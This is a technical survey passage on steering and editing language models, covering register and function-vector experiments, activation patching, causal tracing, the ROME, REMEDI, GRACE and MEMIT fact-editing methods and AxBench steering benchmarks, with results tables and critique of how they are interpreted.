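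Both orders give the same unit but opposite signs. The unit is the visible coordinate, which a model can work out by tallying the moves in any order. The sign is the hidden bit, which a model can get right only by following the moves in order. Another version of the task uses the eight symmetries of a square, which have the same visible coordinates but different rules for the hidden bit. The prompts use arbitrary letters for the moves and states.

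Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move. They then edited the activation at the token that gives the current hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28. If s is the current state and s̃ is the same state with the opposite sign, the edit changes the activation h to

h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the average activation at that token when the state is s, and Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies within 16 chosen directions. The written token stays the same, so the text still gives the old sign. Suppose the text gives −k and the next move is i. The correct next state is i(−k) = j. If the later layers use the edited value k instead, the model should write the sign of ik = −j, which is negative.

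The model's next hidden bit followed the edited state 80 per cent of the time with the quaternions and 91 per cent with the square. When the same kind of edit was made along random directions, or along directions outside the chosen 16, it did so about 2 per cent of the time. Instead of 16 directions, one was enough for the quaternions and two for the square, which makes sense for a single bit. Shih and colleagues call this small part of the activation a register.

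The register seems to come from the training. Under the same edit, the original Qwen model and a copy fine-tuned on the same walks with only the final state as the answer both stayed at chance. A probe could read the current hidden bit perfectly in all three models, since the bit is the token at that position, but only the model trained to write out every state used it in the next step. This shows that a probe can read information that later layers do not rely on.

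### A new state or a new answer

An edit could produce the right bit without changing the state, for example by pushing the model towards a fixed answer. Shih and colleagues test this with what they call a move swap. They take cases in which, from the edited state, the actual next move and another move would lead to opposite bits. If the edit only pushed the model towards a fixed answer, that answer would match the bit for each move equally often. The model's answer matched the bit for the actual move more often, by 57 percentage points with the quaternions and 68 with the square.

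A copied activation might also carry over the answer from the walk it came from. To test this, they took an activation from another walk that had really reached the edited state but then continued to the opposite bit from the one the current move requires, and pasted it into the current walk. The model followed the current move 80 per cent of the time with the quaternions and 90 per cent with the square. In the remaining cases, it followed the other walk's continuation.

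The result doesn't depend on one model family. They repeated the main tests on Mistral-7B, fine-tuned in the same way, and its next bit followed the edited state 93 per cent of the time with the quaternions and 94 per cent with the square. The gaps in the two control tests were between 84 and 89 points.

These controls don't rule out the possibility that the edit just reverses whatever answer the model was about to give. If a move m takes s to x, it takes −s to −x, and the same holds for the hidden bit in the square version. Flipping the bit therefore also flips it after any later sequence of moves, so the correct answer after the edit is always the opposite of the original one, and an edit that only reversed the answer would pass every test. It's hard to see how adding a vector at one token could do that unless later layers combined the vector with the move, so a change in the model's representation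 of the state is still the better explanation. Editing the visible coordinate too would be a stronger test, because the consequences would be more varied.

Shih and colleagues also traced how the edited value reaches the answer. In the quaternion version, they blocked a single attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit. This removed 94 per cent of the model's preference for the edited state over the original. In the square version, no single connection accounted for more than about a quarter of the preference. Blocking four together removed 69 per cent, so a value that occupies one or two directions can still reach the answer by several routes.

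In the tests described above, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. They also ran tests in which the model wrote its own states, and edited its activations only when it had made no mistakes. With the square, 90 per cent of the next bits and 85 per cent of the final answers followed the edit. With the quaternions, the figures were 66 and 72 per cent, and the first was below the 70 per cent threshold for success that the researchers had set in advance. The effect can outlast the edited activation because, once the model has written an altered state, it can read that state from its own text.

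### Function vectors

Most steering vectors are not edits to a known register. Shih and colleagues compare theirs with function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation without being shown how. Todd and colleagues introduced them in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). To build one for translation into Spanish, an engineer goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on prompts that contain several correct examples, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", followed by a new English word. Average each attention head's output at the last token.
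2. Shuffle the Spanish words, so that the examples read "dog → gato" and "cat → perro" and no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct translation rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Add up the average outputs of the few heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector, which the engineer adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer.

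Researchers average step 3 over many prompts, and often over many tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead builds a separate vector from each prompt to study how each example contributes to the vector.

Shih and colleagues first built a function vector for flipping the hidden bit in the quaternion task. It succeeded on 64 per cent of new examples, not far below the 80 per cent for the register edit. But it was 2.19 times as long as the register edit and had a cosine similarity of 0.25 with it. At most 13 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay within the register's 16 directions. They conclude that the function vector does not write directly to the register.

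However, their figures are consistent with a partial overlap. The function vector is 2.19 times as long as the register edit and has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with it, so it extends about 0.56 times as far in the edit's direction as the edit itself. The register edit covers the distance between the averages for the two signs, so a bit more than half of it could move an activation past the midpoint. The function vector may therefore work partly by changing the register, though it also changes much else. Testing the vector with the register directions removed would help settle this.

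### The correspondence hypothesis

A function vector could work by recreating the activation that the model has when it performs the task normally. Shih and colleagues call this the correspondence hypothesis and draw two predictions from it. Copying the normal activation into the same place should work, and the function vector should still work when shrunk to the size of the normal change.

They tested these predictions in two settings, each with 64 new prompts. In one, Qwen2.5-7B had to change verbs from present to past tense, and the edit was at layer 7. In the other, Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English into Spanish, and the edit was at layer 8. Each edit was at the last token of a prompt with shuffled examples. The normal activations came from the same prompt with correct examples.

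For comparison, they replaced the last token's activation with the normal one at the chosen layer and every later layer. With this repeated patch, the right answer was more likely than a wrong alternative on all 64 prompts in both settings. The patch typically multiplied the odds of the right answer over the alternative by about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. On the scale below, 1 means the same average gain in log-odds as the repeated patch, 0 means no gain, and negative numbers mean a move towards the wrong answer.

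| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activation at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Normal activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector shrunk to the size of the normal change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Normal change enlarged to the size of the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
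| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. Copying the normal activation at one layer gave less than 2 per cent of the reference gain, and so did the shrunken function vector. The vectors that worked were much longer than the normal change from shuffled to correct examples. In Qwen, the normal change had a typical length of 2.74 and the function vector had a length of 210.80, 77 times as much. In Llama, the lengths were 0.78 and 20.22, a factor of 26.

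In the walking task, by contrast, copying one activation from a real walk to one token at one layer was enough to change the answer. The model then applied its own rule to the new value, so the researchers could predict its answer for each possible next move. The function vectors changed answers only with a change to the activations far larger than any the model normally produces at that point. Someone who knows only that an answer changed cannot tell these cases apart, and has much less reason to expect the model to handle the next input consistently with the edit.

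The choice of layer may explain part of the result. The edit was made at layer 7 or 8, but all the attention heads used to build the vectors are in later layers, 16 to 18 in Qwen and 13 in Llama. The last token may therefore have received little information about the task by the time of the edit. If so, the normal change there would be small, and copying the token's activation would do little even if the model forms a task state later. The strength settings also account for much of the difference in size between the vectors and the normal change. Shih and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 15 and 10, and without this they would be about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the normal change. A patch at layer 18 or 20 would be a fairer test of whether the model has a normal task state that an engineer can copy. Shih and colleagues note that their result does not rule out a state at another position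 or layer.

Direction mattered much more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task had a substantial positive effect. In Qwen, the vector for a different task did slightly better than the one for the right task, which fits the earlier point that very different vectors can have the same effect. Building a vector from examples of a task therefore does not guarantee that its effect is specific to that task.

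### What the large vectors do

Shih and colleagues next tried adding a function vector at the usual layer and subtracting it again later. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a task state of their own, the effect would have survived the subtraction. For all 14 vectors they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. They found no sign of an early, self-sustaining task state. The vector may instead travel along the residual stream until it reaches the layers that normally read the outputs of those attention heads.

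Another experiment used two arbitrary labels for the answers and switched which label stood for the correct one. Without steering, Qwen followed the switch on 93 per cent of pairs and Llama on 70 per cent. The effect of the function vectors did not follow the switch. The part of the effect that should have moved with the correct answer was slightly negative in both models, and another part stayed with the same label after the switch. The vectors are therefore not a general signal to give the correct answer.

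The vectors don't seem to produce the answer directly either. Adding a vector after the final layer had almost no effect, so the later layers must process the vector for it to work. Shih and colleagues treat this supplementary experiment as inconclusive, because another part of it missed a numerical tolerance. "Forcing an output" fairly describes how strongly the vectors push the model, but nobody has yet worked out how they produce the answer.

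Two settings are not much to generalise from. Shih and colleagues chose them because steering worked well there, so the results concern how successful steering works, not how often it succeeds. The settings differ in model, task, layer and strength, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama may not be due to the models. The edits also left the earlier tokens of the shuffled prompt unchanged. The positive example, the register, exists because the researchers trained models to write out their states in an artificial task. The experiments refute the claim that successful steering always recreates a normal activation at the layer where it is applied, but they do not establish that it rarely does. The register test cannot be repeated on ordinary steering for traits such as honesty or politeness, because no update rule is known for them.

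### Copying from a donor prompt

Even a patch that uses a normal activation can change an answer without transferring the information it contains. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows this with sentences that mention one of two names twice. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Early in its training, the small model Pythia-160M gives "John" a higher score. Replacing the activation at the second "John" with one from a sentence that has "Alice" in that place raised the average score of the correct name relative to the repeated one from −0.753 to 0.200. Random numbers of the same overall size raised it to 0.167, so most of the effect came from destroying the original activation, not from adding information about Alice.

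Dahiya and Blondin transferred information with a narrower edit. They selected attention heads that favour the repeated name and changed only the value vectors these heads read at the first "John", using values from a sentence with another name there. The heads then supported the new name, which random damage would not explain.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) combines both kinds of check in a test of grammar. The test starts with a sentence whose subject requires "is" or "are". A donor sentence changes the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, so it requires the other verb. A control sentence changes only the number of an unrelated noun. The edit picks five SAE features and changes their strengths from their values in the original sentence to their values in the donor. It succeeds only if the preferred verb switches with the donor and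 stays the same with the control.

Researchers commonly rank features by how much removing each one damages the model. When the five features came from the top 50 in this ranking, the edit never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, but it worked 65 per cent of the time in Gemma-2-2B.

Delisle and Tan trace the failures to massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few entries at certain tokens, often the first. These values are so large that nearly all the variation in a layer's activations can lie along a single direction, and many of an SAE's features then serve to rebuild it. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the SAE rebuilds (2, 0) as (1, 0.5) + (1, −0.5). Removing either feature leaves an error of 0.5 in the second entry, which had been zero. This error makes the feature look important, although it may have nothing to do with grammar. Such features also depend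 largely on the random start of the SAE's training. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different start.

They then excluded features that point even partly along the dominant direction and picked five from the top 50 of the rest. The last three columns below give the percentage of successful edits.

| Model | Share of variance along the dominant direction | Usual top 50 | Top 50 after exclusion | After exclusion, with the change doubled |
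|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0 | 9.0 | 49.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 0 | 31.9 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0 | 4.2 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 64.8 | 64.8 | 78.7 |

Exclusion helped in the three models with an overwhelmingly dominant direction and made no difference in Gemma, which supports their explanation. But massive activations can't explain all the failures, because most edits in those three models still failed after the exclusion. In Pythia-160M, every edit failed whichever ranking they used.

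Doubling the change helped a lot with the better features, switching the verb in about half the sentences or more. With features from the usual top 50, it still achieved almost nothing in the first three models, so extra strength alone was not enough. The better features evidently carry some information about the subject's number, but setting five of them to the donor's values is usually too weak a change to outweigh the rest of the activation.

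## Changing a stored fact in the weights or in the activations

Suppose an engineer wants a language model to treat the Eiffel Tower as a building in Rome. This task is useful for comparing weight edits with activation edits because both have the same goal and, unlike a change in politeness, the new fact has consequences that one can check. The model should name Rome however the question is worded, and it should still place the Louvre in Paris. It is less clear whether related facts should change too, such as where the tower's builders came from.

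### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for the place where a model recalls such a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The software records every activation.
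2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the starting vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the software adds the noise again but puts back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers continue from there.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the corrupted run to the restored run measures how much that one activation matters. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected.

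Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues then froze the MLPs at their corrupted values and restored the activations again. Restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so those activations must have worked through the MLPs above them. The researchers concluded that the middle MLPs add stored information about the Eiffel Tower to the residual stream at the token "Tower", and that attention in later layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

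### Writing the new fact into a matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes W, the last matrix of the MLP in one middle layer. It treats W as a store that maps a key k, representing the subject, to a value Wk, representing facts about the subject.

To find the key k\* for the Eiffel Tower, ROME runs the model on the name after 50 short random texts and averages the inputs to W at "Tower". It then finds the new value v\* with an activation edit. The software replaces the MLP's output at "Tower" with a vector, and gradient descent adjusts that vector until the model answers "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower. All the weights stay the same up to this point. Only then does ROME change the matrix to

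Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives v\*, so the model now produces the new value without any change to its activations at inference time. C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from Wikipedia text. If C were the identity matrix, the update would be the same kind of rank-one update that reproduces a prompt's effect on one token. Using the real C makes the update change the outputs for common inputs less.

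For example, let W be the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 1) and v\* = (1, 6). Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so ordinary keys are usually larger in their first entry. Then v\* − Wk\* = (0, 5) and C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), and the update adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 4). The new matrix sends k\* to (1, 6). It also shifts the output for the key (1, 0) by 1 and the output for (0, 1) by 4. Without C, both would shift by 2.5.

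ROME therefore turns an activation edit at one token into a weight edit that applies to every token in every text. The size of the effect on a token depends on how much its key overlaps with k\*.

To test this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrased prompts and questions about similar subjects. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. For similar subjects, the true answer should stay more probable. The table gives success rates in GPT-2 XL as percentages.

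| Method | Original prompt | Rephrased prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either changed neighbouring facts or failed on rephrased prompts, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. The success rates are lenient because an edit counts as a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. After ROME's edits, the new answer was more probable by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompts, but only 62.7 on rephrased ones.

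The edit also affected longer text. In an example on Meng and colleagues' project page, the edited model answered a prompt about travelling from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower as if the tower were in Rome. Fifteen volunteers compared texts written after 50 different edits. When judging which text was more consistent with the new fact, they were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's as the limited fine-tuning's, but they found ROME's somewhat less fluent. The model also made up supporting details, such as crediting the physicist Pierre Curie with inventing the first vaccine after an edit changed his field to medicine.

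### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts are stored. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit to a fact should work better at a layer where that fact has a strong tracing effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly.

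Tracing did not predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relation. For many facts, tracing effects were strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at other layers also changed them. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

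ROME achieved 99 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. Tracing may therefore have had little variation in editing success to predict, and the last layer may be responsible for much of the 94.7 per cent. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with rephrased prompts, neighbouring subjects, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods.

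They also tried edits that seemed more likely to depend on where a fact is stored, such as erasing it or making the model more confident of it. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when they fine-tuned the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is nearly the situation that tracing creates. Even then, ignoring the tracing results and choosing an early or middle layer worked better.

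The residual stream may explain this, because each layer adds its output to it. Suppose five layers each add one unit in favour of "Paris". An edit to another layer that adds ten units in favour of "Rome" can outweigh them without changing the weights that produced "Paris". Hase and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis but do not test it. They also see a problem with it, because later layers depend on receiving the right input, so it should matter where the new information enters.

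Restoring an activation shows that later layers can recover the answer from it. But that activation is the sum of everything earlier layers have added, so the experiment does not show which weights produced the information or which are best to change. Tracing may still help with choices that are the same for all facts. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. On average over many facts, ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL also generalised best around layer 18, in the region that tracing had picked out. For a particular fact, it is better to choose the layer by trying several.

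Many researchers have also tested claims about where a model stores something by editing that location and seeing the behaviour change. But if edits work almost anywhere, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stores it there.

### Editing the word that names the tower

Since ROME begins with an activation edit, one could stop there and leave the weights alone. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, do roughly this with a method called REMEDI. It replaces the activation at the last token of the entity's name with

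z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

To make a language model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, REMEDI runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and averages the activations over "is in Rome" to get a vector, h_attr. When a user's prompt mentions the tower, REMEDI adds W h_attr + b to the activation at "Tower". W and b are REMEDI's own parameters, learned by gradient descent with the language model frozen. The transforms in *ReFT* are learned the same way, but REMEDI's shift depends on a description of the new fact. ROME has to optimise a new vector for every fact, whereas REMEDI trains once, on 5,000 examples, and can then insert facts it was not trained on.

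Training makes the new answer more likely and the old one less likely. It also penalises changes to the model's predictions for the words between the name and the answer, because otherwise the model might repeat "Rome" everywhere.

Hernandez and colleagues used GPT-J to compare REMEDI with weight edits on CounterFact. They also tried stating the new fact at the start of the prompt.

| Method | New answer preferred (%) | Neighbourhood score (%) | Consistency | Essence |
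|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |

Consistency measures how closely the model's text matches Wikipedia articles about other things that have the new property. Essence measures how similar the model's descriptions of the entity are before and after the edit. ROME scores higher than REMEDI on both, so the argument for editing activations depends on the results for the neighbours.

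That case is weaker than it looks. REMEDI scored 100 because nobody applied it to the neighbouring subjects, so the score doesn't measure how precise the edit is. ROME's shortfall is probably also smaller than the 21 per cent that Hernandez and colleagues report. Their scores for ROME and fine-tuning are almost the same as the 78.9 and 10.3 that Meng and colleagues had measured in GPT-J. On that earlier measure, the unedited model scores only 83.0 because it sometimes prefers the wrong answer for a neighbour.

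REMEDI's main advantage is that the operator can choose when to apply the edit. The model could place the tower in a new city for one user who is writing a novel and keep it in Paris for everyone else. But the operator has to keep a list of facts, and another program has to detect each mention of the tower and decide whether to apply the edit there. REMEDI does not do this detection, and its scores would not reflect mistakes at this step.

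REMEDI can also make a model use the information in its prompt more reliably. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a sentence from a person's biography and asked it to choose the person's occupation from 28 options. It was right 55 per cent of the time. When REMEDI also added the information from that sentence to the activation at the person's name, accuracy rose to 71 per cent. With the edit but without the sentence in the prompt, accuracy was 66 per cent. However, GPT-J dates from 2021, and the researchers note that GPT-4 mostly handled their example prompts without any edit, so REMEDI may no longer have an advantage over prompting for simple facts.

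### Swapping in a stored activation

An activation edit can also be permanent. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) keep a table of edits beside one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a replacement value and a radius. The key is an activation that once led to a mistake. When a new activation reaches the layer, the software finds the nearest key. If the activation lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as usual.

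To change the tower's location, the engineer would run "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and save the activation at "of" as the key. The engineer would then use a hundred steps of gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Rome".

GRACE adjusts the radii in its table as it handles new mistakes. Suppose a key has a radius of 1 and a new mistake occurs at a distance of 1.6. A new key there would also start with a radius of 1, so the two regions would overlap. If both should give the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old region and adds no new key. If the answers differ, it adds a key and sets both radii to 0.8, half the distance between the keys.

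GRACE fails when distance is a poor guide to meaning. If the radius is too small, "Where can I see the Eiffel Tower?" falls outside it and the model still answers Paris. If it is too large, the model may also place the Louvre in Rome, particularly if the edit is in an early layer, where the activation at "of" may reflect little more than the word itself. Hartvigsen and colleagues saw this trade-off when they made 3,000 edits to T5, a small question-answering model. Larger starting radii gave better answers to new wordings of the edited questions but interfered more with other questions. Edits carried over to new wordings when the keys were in the middle of the network, but not when they were in a late layer with a small radius, where GRACE also lost many earlier edits.

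A GRACE entry applies until someone deletes it, and deleting it restores the model's old behaviour on the inputs it covered. An engineer can also undo a ROME edit, as with LoRA, by subtracting the matrix it added, if someone kept a copy. GRACE's table shows which edits are in place, whereas edits to the weights are hard to identify by inspecting them.

### Facts that depend on the edited one

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used ROME to edit a model, mostly GPT-2, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then tested whether the model would draw conclusions from the new fact, as a person would. The edit worked as long as the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When prompted about Rome instead, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and when asked about Paris, it still placed the Eiffel Tower there.

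Two-step questions failed in a similar way. After an edit that changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the model answered "English" when the prompt named her but "French" when the prompt described her through a film she had appeared in. Under the formula, the update acts strongly only on inputs that resemble k\*, which comes from the last token of her name. A prompt that never names her may never produce that key, which could explain the failure.

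Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in one direction, so changing the reverse form of a fact takes a second edit. REMEDI must share this limitation, because it edits the token that names the entity and can't do so if that token is missing. GRACE has a different form of the limitation. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, updating the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID doesn't change the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

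ROME edits can also spread too far, or unevenly. In one example from the LessWrong post, an edit to the origin of cheese changed the answers for some individual cheeses but not for "fromage". The post also reports that after another project edited the Louvre's location to Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". These tests were informal and, according to the post, the results depended heavily on the wording.

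The best evidence that an activation edit can also change related properties comes from an experiment with common nouns. Hernandez and colleagues used REMEDI to add a feature to each noun, such as "made of metal" to "olive", and measured the probability of features that people associate with the new one, such as being shiny. The edit raised the probability of these associated features by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 when the prompt stated the new feature. The probability of random features rose by only 0.2 points.

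This shows association, but not necessarily inference. When the researchers changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice. Opera is often associated with Italy, but a change of profession doesn't imply a different birthplace. The same tendency produced the shiny olive and Euler's new birthplace, but an evaluator who wants the edit to spread would count the first as a success, and one who wants it to stay narrow would count the second as damage.

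### Making many edits

Each ROME edit slightly changes the output for other keys, and these changes add up. In GPT-J, ROME worked for 10 successive edits, but its performance was declining by 32. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer the higher probability in 50.2 per cent of cases, and did the same for the right answer on neighbours in 50.2 per cent, both about chance.

MEMIT reduces the problem by calculating all the edits together and spreading them over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, put the keys for all the new facts in the columns of a matrix K and change each layer's W by

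Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of R are the changes in output that this layer should supply. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly the update protects existing facts. For a single new fact, the formula is the same as ROME's but with a larger denominator. If s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, the layer supplies only s/(1 + s) of the requested change, or 80 per cent when s is 4. ROME makes the full change regardless of its effect on other facts.

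As in ROME, the target comes from an activation edit, but here the edit is to the residual stream after the last of the chosen layers. In GPT-J, the six chosen layers are 3 to 8. The change to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap to the target, the change to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, where the change is meant to close the rest. The software recomputes the activations after each step because every change affects the layers above.

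After 10,000 simultaneous edits, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the original prompts, 88.6 per cent of the rephrased ones and 73.7 per cent of the neighbours. Unedited GPT-J scored 83.5 per cent on the neighbours. Fine-tuning did about as well as MEMIT on the original prompts, but it made the model's text so repetitive that the model was of little use. MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights.

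In practice, corrections usually arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, using 2,000 facts from CounterFact. The model forgot gradually at first and then catastrophically. Scores on neighbouring subjects fell throughout, as they had with ROME. The model collapsed later with MEMIT than with ROME and was less likely to break down because of a single bad edit, but some of MEMIT's edits never took effect. MEMIT's success with 10,000 facts therefore depends on having all the facts at once.

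Hartvigsen and colleagues designed GRACE for corrections that arrive one by one. They tested it on 1,392 false sentences from machine-written biographies, replacing each with a sentence from Wikipedia. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on this kind of text and then made the edits in sequence. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Method | Ordinary web text | Corrected sentences | Sentences that were already accurate |
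|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.98 | 132.7 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,449.3 | 28.14 | 107.76 |
| ROME | 30.28 | 103.82 | 14.02 |
| GRACE | 15.84 | 7.14 | 10.00 |

GRACE did far better than ROME on all three kinds of text. The test is difficult for ROME, which was built to change the answer to a short prompt, not to install whole sentences. GRACE needed 1,341 keys for the 1,392 corrections, so it mostly looked up each one separately. On T5, where many questions were rephrasings of one another, 137 keys covered 1,000 edits. After these edits, T5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on the edited questions and 0.69 on its original test, down from 0.72. Searching the table made T5 about a third slower, however many entries the table held.

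GRACE avoids most interference because a given activation triggers at most one entry. REMEDI's edits don't build up, since each one ends with the run, but several can be active at once if a prompt mentions several edited entities. Hernandez and colleagues' main tests don't show what happens then, because they change one entity at a time. Ostermann and colleagues report mixed or thin evidence on whether steering edits combine without harmful interactions for every type of steering they review.

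## Benchmarks against prompting and fine-tuning

A user can get a chatbot to talk about baseball by asking it to, so an activation edit is worth the extra work only if it does something better than prompting or fine-tuning. Before 2025, researchers mostly tested steering on small, narrow tasks. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on how well they made a model bring a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests. Prompting did best, fine-tuning came next, and most steering methods did badly. In 2026, other groups reported activation edits that match or beat prompting on this benchmark, but they train those edits with gradient descent, much like LoRA.

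### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench, published in January 2025, takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with machine-written labels such as "numerical references or identifiers". It uses the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, small open models from Google, and edits one of two layers in each. Each of the four combinations of model and layer has 500 concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, wrote 72 answers that contain it, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other requests served as 72 negative examples.

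In the test, the model answers ten everyday requests per concept. Steering methods get 14 attempts at each request, with a different strength each time. Wu and colleagues use five of the requests to pick the best strength for that concept and score the method on the other five. A language model acts as judge and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it responds to the request (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

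3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it counts as zero if any rating is zero.

Suppose a baseball vector produces an answer that is full of baseball and does what the user asked, but reads a little awkwardly. It is rated 2 for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, so its score is 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Doubling the vector's strength then makes the text break down into repeated baseball words. The fluency rating drops to 0, which brings the score to 0 even if the other two ratings stay at 2. An ordinary average would have fallen only from 1.67 to 1.33.

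The formula can produce only five values: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Any average below 1 means that some answers scored zero. Prompting averaged 0.731 on one of the Gemma-2-2B settings, so at least 27 per cent of its answers must have scored zero. A perfect 2 seems rare. In *Steer Like the LLM*, even prompted answers from Gemma-2-9B had an average fluency rating of only 1.13, so 1.5 is close to the best score to expect from a typical answer.

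### The first results

The table gives steering scores averaged over the four settings. It also shows how well each method detects a concept, measured as the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it (0.5 is chance).

| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
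| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is far behind prompting and fine-tuning, but this depends on how the methods are classified. They list LoReFT under fine-tuning, though it leaves the weights frozen and changes only activations. An activation edit therefore came second, ahead of both kinds of weight edit. The methods in the upper half of the table were fitted to the desired answers by gradient descent, unlike most of those in the lower half. For example, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, steers by adding a fixed vector, as the difference between averages does, but scores more than twice as high.

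The supervised steering vector scored 0.001 in AxBench at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, even though gradient descent fitted it to the desired answers too. This failure probably came from details such as how Wu and colleagues scaled the vector, because *Steer Like the LLM* reports a score of 0.504 at the same layer for a vector trained in nearly the same way.

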